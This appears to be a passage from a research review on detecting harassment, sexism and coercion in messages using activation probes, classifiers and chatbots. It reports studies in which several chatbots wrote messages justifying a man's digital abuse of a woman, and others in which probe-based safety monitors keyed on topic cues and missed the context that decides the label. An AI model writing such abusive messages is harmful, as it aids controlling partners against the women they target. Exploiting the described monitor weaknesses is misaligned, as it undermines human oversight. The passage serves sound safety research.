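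The self-harm probes worked best in the last 3% to 7% of the network, whereas the toxicity signal was strongest in the middle or middle-to-late layers. This may be because the self-harm probes read only the last token, and the model needs several layers to carry information there from earlier words. The self-harm directions from the first and last thirds of each network were far from parallel, with average cosine similarities between 0.14 and 0.38. A direction from one layer may therefore fail in another, even in the same language.

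### Sexism in Hausa

Muhammad, Hassan and Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa*, studied sexism, a label closer to harassment, in a major West African language. They asked 66 speakers how they understood sexism, collected examples from them, and added human translations of English sexist texts. They tested ordinary classifiers and chatbots, not internal features, so their scores are a baseline for judging a feature-based detector.

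| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, given 5 examples | 0.86 |
| XLM-R, a multilingual text model | 0.84 |
| BERT | 0.81 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, given 10 examples | 0.73 |
| Support vector machine | 0.65 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the toxicity figures, because the texts and labels differ. They may also be too high because the non-sexist texts came from a different Hausa dataset. A classifier could score well partly by telling the datasets apart, just as a probe can rely on length when the negatives are easy. Only 12.9% of the speakers were women, which may have affected what counted as sexist.

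The errors resemble those of the self-harm probes. GPT-5 flagged a sentence that only asked whether a woman is better off at home and missed a sarcastic remark about women. Muhammad and colleagues report that such questions and idioms caused many false positives. An internal feature would have to distinguish asking about a sexist belief from asserting one, and the toxicity results don't show that it could.

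### One million messages

Most of these tests used roughly equal numbers of positive and negative texts. Harassment is much rarer than that in ordinary traffic. Suppose that a platform handles one million messages and 0.5% of them are harassing. That makes 5,000 harassing messages and 995,000 others. A detector that catches 90% of harassment and has a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce

$$0.90 \times 5{,}000 = 4{,}500 \text{ correct flags}, \qquad 0.05 \times 995{,}000 = 49{,}750 \text{ false flags}$$

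The detector's precision on the platform is 4,500 / 54,250, or about 8%, so moderators would read about 11 harmless messages for each harassing one. On a test set with equal numbers of harassing and harmless messages, the same detector would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92, compared with an F1 of 0.15 on the platform. An F1 above 0.90 on balanced data, like the English toxicity score, is therefore possible even when most of the messages a detector flags in use are harmless.

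Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than catching the remaining 10% of harassing messages. The table keeps the number caught at 4,500 as the false-alarm rate falls, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold usually misses more.

| False-alarm rate | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,750 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,950 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 995 | 82% |

Hard negatives, which are harmless messages that resemble harassment, matter because most of a detector's alarms can be false. Jokes between friends, quoted threats and requests for advice might be a small share of all messages and still be several times as common as real harassment.

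Rarity also makes it harder to set a threshold for each language. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language in their main comparison of methods. If 0.5% of messages are harassing, someone would have to read about 6,400 to find 32 harassing ones. Thirty-two harmless messages are also far too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 5%, since the expected numbers of false alarms are 0.3 and 1.6.

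Harmless messages are easy to collect, and adding more of them can improve a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam using one to ten spam emails. For the five best probes, using 1,750 legitimate emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails raised the AUROC by 0.045 on average and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 9 percentage points. When they applied the probes to text messages, however, the extra emails reduced that share by 3 points. Tyagi and Heimersheim also point out that spam is a simple concept for a language model. Harassment may be harder to detect, since an otherwise ordinary message can be harassing if its recipient has already said no.

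## Why consent and coercion are harder to detect than a topic

The message "OK, I'll send it" could come from a woman sharing a recipe or from a woman giving in to a threat. An insult is usually visible in the message that contains it, but nothing in these words shows whether she agreed freely. The argument that consent is harder to detect than a topic generalises this example, and it has three premises:

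1. Whether a person has consented depends on who asked, what the two of them said before, what pressure there was and who had the authority to agree.
2. A detector reads only the text that it receives.
3. Those circumstances can differ while that text stays the same.

The same text can therefore need opposite labels. A model computes the same activations for the same tokens, so a detector must give both cases the same score. Suppose people write "OK, I'll send it" freely 90 times and under threat 10 times. However good its features are, a detector given only those words must either flag none of the messages and miss the 10 coerced ones, or flag them all and be wrong about the other 90.

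### Can the conversation supply the context?

The first premise follows from the definition of consent. The third premise is true of only some messages. "Say yes or I'll tell your boss" contains both the pressure and the request, so a detector could recognize the coercion without further context.

The obvious reply concerns the second premise, because a platform can give the detector the whole conversation. Some tools already work this way. *SafeSpeech* (2025) describes one that summarises long conversations in chunks and groups the summaries by participant, so that users can spot patterns such as coercive control. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a set of guardrails for AI agents that handle private information, deals with conversations in which every message looks harmless but the whole leads to a violation. It measures how much each turn changes the activation:

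$$v_t = \frac{a(x_{1:t}) - a(x_{1:t-1})}{\Delta t}$$

Here $a(x_{1:t})$ is the activation after the model has read everything up to turn $t$. A threat might produce a large change even if the "OK" that follows it doesn't. The method targets people who manipulate an AI agent, so whether it works for threats between two people is an open question.

Context should change far more labels for consent than for toxicity, because "OK", unlike an insult, has no meaning until the reader knows the question. Studies of toxic language suggest that context seldom matters for toxicity. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) compared labels for 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with and without the surrounding conversation. The label changed for 13 comments (5.2%), with nine becoming more toxic and four less. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) notes that models struggle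 to learn from such cases because they are so rare. Neither study measured how context affects labels for consent.

Even a long conversation can leave out the evidence of coercion. Someone may have made a threat face to face or on another app, and two colleagues have no reason to mention in their messages that one can fire the other. Giving a detector more of the conversation therefore works only when the pressure is in writing and the detector receives that part.

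### Receiving the context without using it

The reply also depends on the detector using the context it receives. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested this for written rules, the closest studied analogue to permission. Their detector is a difference in means computed from labelled examples of following and breaking a rule. It takes a rule and a scenario, such as a company keeping personal data for 400 days when the limit is 90, and scores whether the scenario breaks the rule. Its average AUROC over 20 areas of regulation was 0.952. The AUROC was 0.955 when the researchers deleted the rule and refitted the detector, and also 0.955 with a rule from an unrelated area, so the detector seems to have learned which scenarios sound like violations.

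The rule may have been unnecessary in that dataset, so the researchers built another that required it. Each of 200 templates has two rules and two scenarios. For example, one rule could require a company to delete data within 90 days, and the other could require it to keep the data for at least a year. The company keeps the data for 30 days in one scenario and 400 days in the other. Each scenario breaks one rule and follows the other, so neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label.

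| Detector | AUROC | Templates with all four combinations right |
|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 0.500 | 0% |
| Direction computed from other texts | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on this dataset | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Latent Policy Guard, a moderation model that receives the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Chatbot allowed one token for its answer | 0.507 | 0% |
| The same chatbot, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

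Random guessing would get all four combinations right in 6.25% of templates, and a detector that ignores the rule cannot get all four right in any template. The last row shows that the text contains enough information to answer, although that result comes from only 40 templates and the chatbot used far more computation than the other detectors. In a separate test, Latent Policy Guard identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but replacing that clause with one that permitted the conduct changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

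A consent detector could go wrong in the same way. Given both "You can have the car on Saturday" and "He took it on Sunday", it might still respond only to whether taking a car sounds bad. The study doesn't establish this, because its rules concern regulation and its labels come from comparing numbers, but it gives a reason to test whether a consent feature responds to the relation between what someone allowed and what happened.

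### Same topic, opposite labels

A topic is often the easiest thing for a detector to learn. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) lists ten keyword patterns under the heading "sexual coercion". The patterns match requests for erotic writing or role-play, but none match threats or refusals. A detector trained on labels from such a list would learn to recognise sexual content, whether or not anyone was pressured.

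*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) measured what happens when the topic can't be used to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. The study uses 450 pairs of English requests to a chatbot. The requests in each pair have the same subject and a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask how to adapt a malicious program for an attack, and the other how to analyse the program after an attack.

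For each of five models, Schwarz computed a difference-in-means direction from 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, then set a threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. Both then stayed fixed. The table shows the results for the main set of 70 pairs.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
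|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The detectors flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless requests. With the same thresholds, they flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, even though those prompts also contain dangerous-sounding words. A good result on one set of hard negatives therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

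The harmful request in a pair usually scored higher than its partner, so the scores contained some information about harmfulness. But the topic also affects both scores. Suppose two requests about malware score 9 (harmful) and 7 (harmless), and two about lock-picking score 6 (harmful) and 4 (harmless). Both pairs are in the right order, but the harmless malware request scores above the harmful lock-picking one. Flagging every request that scores 6 or higher wrongly includes the harmless malware request, while raising the threshold to 8 misses the harmful lock-picking request.

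Choosing a new threshold from matched pairs helped only partly. On held-out pairs, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. Other classifiers trained on the same broad data made the opposite mistake at their own fixed thresholds, flagging at most 21% of the harmless requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Training on the matched pairs worked much better. In the three models Schwarz tested this way, new classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, and 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets. So the activations did distinguish the two kinds of request, and the original direction had missed much of the difference. Training on matched pairs may not be the only remedy. A method that used about 3,000 reviewed requests from 43 categories and allowed for variation within the categories reached 0.945 to 0.974 without training on the pairs, but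 with a fixed threshold it still flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless requests.

The success of matched training may be partly due to leftover clues in the wording. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.955 when trained on the same pairs, and adding activations to text-based classifiers did not clearly improve them. Language models drafted all the requests, and one researcher reviewed them. A second model, acting as a judge, agreed with 94% of the labels but only 72% of the claims that paired requests had a similar form.

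None of the pairs is about consent. Each one states what the user wants done, whereas a conversation about consent may leave out the fact that decides the label. The results are relevant to the easier cases, where the text shows the pressure. A direction computed from scenes of obvious coercion and unrelated everyday scenes might well get an excellent AUROC and still flag most free agreements about sex, money or phone tracking as coerced. Matched scenes would be the natural training data, but the study doesn't show that they would work for consent, particularly outside English.

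### How chatbots respond to coercion

Three studies tested how chatbots respond when consent is absent or defective. None measured the models' activations, so a poor answer could mean either that the model didn't detect the problem or that it did but its answer didn't reflect this.

Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, gave seven chatbots one scenario in nine languages. A woman's partner wants to track her phone and says she would have nothing to hide if she loved him. She asks for help writing a letter that apologises for resisting and takes all the blame. The researchers varied the partner's motive in four ways and his distress in two, and ran every version seven times on each chatbot, for a total of 3,528 replies. They scored whether the chatbot refused to write the letter and, separately, whether it named the situation as control or coercion.

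GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to write the letter in any of the nine languages. The table covers the other five chatbots. The last three columns give the share of replies that pointed out the man's control over the woman when she mentioned only his love, when she added that he wants to keep her safe, and when she added that an ex had cheated on him.

| Language | Refused the letter | Named control: love only | Named control: safety | Named control: ex cheated |
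|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 76% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| English | 70% | 64% | 61% | 54% |
| Catalan | 61% | 79% | 84% | 79% |
| Russian | 55% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| French | 52% | 66% | 74% | 71% |
| Arabic | 50% | 60% | 73% | 50% |
| Spanish | 47% | 69% | 84% | 67% |
| Hindi | 36% | 53% | 83% | 40% |
| Chinese | 20% | 60% | 70% | 63% |

Refusing the letter and naming the control are different abilities. In the love-only version, chatbots named the control almost as often in Chinese as in English, but they refused the letter far less often in Chinese. A direction for model refusal would therefore be a poor substitute for a coercion feature.

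After correction for multiple comparisons, only Chinese and Hindi had reliably lower refusal rates than English. The amount of training text doesn't explain the order of the languages. Chinese has far more digital text than Catalan or Hebrew, and none of the nine languages is as poorly resourced as Amharic or Tajik. Language family doesn't explain it either, since Hebrew and Arabic are both Semitic. The developer's language may matter more. DeepSeek refused 84% of the time in English and 2% in Chinese, and Qwen refused 96% of the time in English and 25% in Chinese. Chang and colleagues suggest that these developers may have done less safety training in Chinese than American firms did in English, but they can't confirm this from their data.

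The partner's motive shouldn't affect whether his behaviour counts as control, because the pressure is the same in every version. But in Hindi, chatbots named the control in 83% of replies when he wanted to keep her safe and in 40% when his ex had cheated. They may be responding to phrases that often appear in discussions of controlling partners. When he was more distressed, the share of replies naming the control rose from 65% to 73%, and refusals rose from 48% to 56%. These effects did not differ reliably between languages.

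Every version of the scenario contains coercion, so a chatbot that called all location sharing controlling would have a naming rate of 100%. The study would need matching scenes of couples who share their locations happily to show whether chatbots can distinguish coerced sharing from willing sharing.

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, varied consent history directly, though only in English. They asked six chatbots to write a message in which a man justifies digital abuse. Their prompts combined five relationships, from wife to stranger, with four kinds of abuse, four consent histories and four strengths of refusal by the woman. Each of the 320 combinations had five wordings, for a total of 1,600 prompts per chatbot. Four chatbots refused less than 1% of them. The table shows how often the other two wrote the message, out of 400 prompts per row.

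| The woman's consent history or refusal | ChatGPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| She never consented | 44 | 23 |
| She consented before, in a different situation | 40 | 7 |
| She explicitly withdrew consent | 42 | 3 |
| Her earlier consent was unclear | 16 | 21 |
| She went silent or avoided him | 82 | 29 |
| She said she was uncomfortable | 15 | 10 |
| She clearly told him no | 9 | 14 |
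| She blocked or reported him, or consulted a lawyer | 36 | 1 |

Neither ChatGPT nor Claude became steadily stricter as the woman's refusal grew stronger. ChatGPT wrote the message four times as often when she had blocked him or taken similar action as when she had clearly said no. The relationship mattered more than consent history, which had little consistent effect. In 300 matched pairs, replacing a phrase such as "a stranger" with one such as "my wife" made ChatGPT write the message 4.4 times as often and Claude 10.8 times as often. The researchers chose many of these pairs from combinations in which a chatbot had already complied, so the ratios don't apply to ordinary use.

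Adding a preamble about a European directive on violence against women made all six chatbots refuse nearly everything. The four permissive ones were evidently able to refuse such requests, so a model can represent something that its behaviour doesn't show. But all 320 combinations describe abuse, even though the consent history varies, so this study also lacks harmless scenes.

In the third study, *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers's experiment on deception, using eight models in place of people. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points. In one version the clerk lies about what the product is, and in the other about whether the purchase earns points. In each session, a model read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how far the customer had consented and how much the lie mattered to him.

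| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, lie about the product | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent, lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| Importance, lie about the product | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Importance, lie about the points | 6.31 | 6.41 |

People thought that the lie about the points mattered more, yet they saw more consent in that version. Seven of the eight models reproduced this odd ordering, but their ratings of consent were much lower than people's. If ratings above the midpoint of 4 count as consent, the customer consented despite the lie about the points according to the average human rating, but not the average model rating. A probe trained on labels from these models would learn their stricter standard. Sommers's article appeared in 2020 and may have been in the models' training data, so the matching order is weaker evidence than it looks. Arbel reports no comparison between languages.

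### A test for an internal detector

These designs could be combined to test for an internal coercion or consent feature, adding the harmless scenes that the chatbot studies left out. Suppose Ana and Ben are adults who live together, and Ben wants to see where Ana's phone is. The scenes come in pairs that differ in one respect.

| What differs | First version | Second version | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
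| Pressure | Ana would rather not share her location. Ben says that's fine, and she later shares it | Ana would rather not share her location. Ben threatens to throw her out, and she shares it | No |
| Consent history | Ana has told Ben to look whenever he likes. He looks | Ana told Ben last week to stop looking. He looks | No |
| Refusal strength | Ana says, "No, stop looking." He looks | Ana says she likes having her lunch hour to herself. He looks | Yes |

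In the first pair, both versions should end with the same message from Ana, such as "OK, I've turned it on". A detector that uses only that message must give both versions the same score, so any difference in scores comes from the context. In the last pair, a good consent feature should give both versions similar scores, because an indirect refusal is still a refusal.

A test also needs to control for word cues, and it can do this with crossed rules like those of Sadhu and colleagues. Ana tells Ben either that he may look while she is hiking but not while she is at work, or the reverse. Ben then looks at one of those times. Each statement and each act appears equally often with each label, so a detector can succeed only by relating what Ben did to what Ana allowed.

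Coerced agreement also has to be separated from threats in general. Ben either asks or threatens, and Ana either agrees or refuses. If $s$ is the average score for each combination, the useful quantity is

$$I = (s_{\text{threat, agrees}} - s_{\text{threat, refuses}}) - (s_{\text{asks, agrees}} - s_{\text{asks, refuses}})$$

A unit that responds only to threats might average 5 for both threat scenes and 1 for the others, so $I = (5 - 5) - (1 - 1) = 0$. A unit that responds to coerced agreement might average 5 when Ana gives in to a threat and 1 otherwise, so $I = 4$. A unit that responds to described refusal would also have $I = 0$, because Ana's refusal changes its score equally whether Ben asks or threatens.

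Native speakers should write the scenes, as in the earlier test for wanting and agreement. They would work from a list of who asked, what Ana allowed and whether Ben threatened her. Her remark about her lunch hour might not sound like a refusal in Korean or Hausa, so the writer could choose something that does. Other native speakers should then label the scenes without seeing the list. The languages could include Spanish and Catalan, Hebrew and Arabic, and some with much less digital text, such as Amharic.

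Within each pair that needs different labels, the researcher checks whether the coerced or unpermitted version scores higher. With $n$ pairs, of which $N_c$ are in the right order and $N_t$ are tied, the result is

$$A = \frac{N_c + \frac{1}{2} N_t}{n}$$

Like AUROC, $A$ doesn't depend on a threshold. But pairs can be in the right order even when no single threshold works, as with the requests about malware and lock-picking. The researcher therefore also needs the AUROC over all scenes and the share of free agreements that a fixed threshold flags.

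Small samples would make the languages hard to compare. If the feature ordered about 85% of pairs correctly in each of two languages, the difference between them would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points with 100 pairs per language. About 400 pairs per language would reduce that to 5 points.

### Wrong flags, missed coercion and privacy

Some couples tease each other in language that would be frightening between strangers, and some adults write erotic fiction together in which a character resists. Wrongly flagging them could get their accounts suspended or show their private messages to a moderator. Where their relationship is illegal or dangerous, that exposure could seriously harm them. If a detector misses real coercion, it can leave someone under threat without help, and the harm is worse if anyone treats the low score as evidence that the person consented.

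How readily a detector should flag depends on the relative cost of the two errors. If a wrong flag costs $C_w$ and a missed case costs $C_m$, flagging is worthwhile when the probability of coercion is above

$$\frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}$$

If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a wrong flag, flagging is worthwhile when the probability of coercion is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a missed case is only 5 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. If coercion were as rare as harassment was in the earlier example, where 8% of flags were correct, flagging would be worthwhile only in the first case. The harm of a wrong flag also depends on what the flag does. Mistakenly sending the recipient a private note about how to block someone does little harm. Wrongly suspending an account does much more, so suspension calls for stronger evidence.

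More context could reduce both missed cases and wrong flags. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), when seeing the conversation changed annotators' labels, it mostly changed them from toxic to non-toxic, so it mainly removed wrong flags. But the detector would have to read more of people's messages, including those about their health, their children and other people who never agreed to it. To limit this, it could read earlier messages only when the latest one seems to need them, much as *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* proposes for moderators. That suits ambiguous insults better than coercion, where the message that most needs context may be a bland "OK" that doesn't seem to need any.

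Reading activations doesn't avoid the privacy problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes proposals to save computation by reusing features that a model has already computed. That saving applies when someone talks to a chatbot, which has to process the conversation anyway. For messages between two people, the platform would have to run a model over text it might otherwise never have analysed. Keeping the activations and deleting the text isn't fully private either. Schwarz warns that someone might reconstruct part of the text from the activations or link them to other records.

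A more private option is to run the detector only when one of the participants submits the conversation. The other person still hasn't agreed, but the platform no longer reads everyone's messages to find a few cases. This would help someone who already suspects something is wrong, but it would miss people like the woman in the location-sharing scenario, who thinks she is the one who should apologise. It could also put someone at risk if a controlling partner checks her phone and finds the report.
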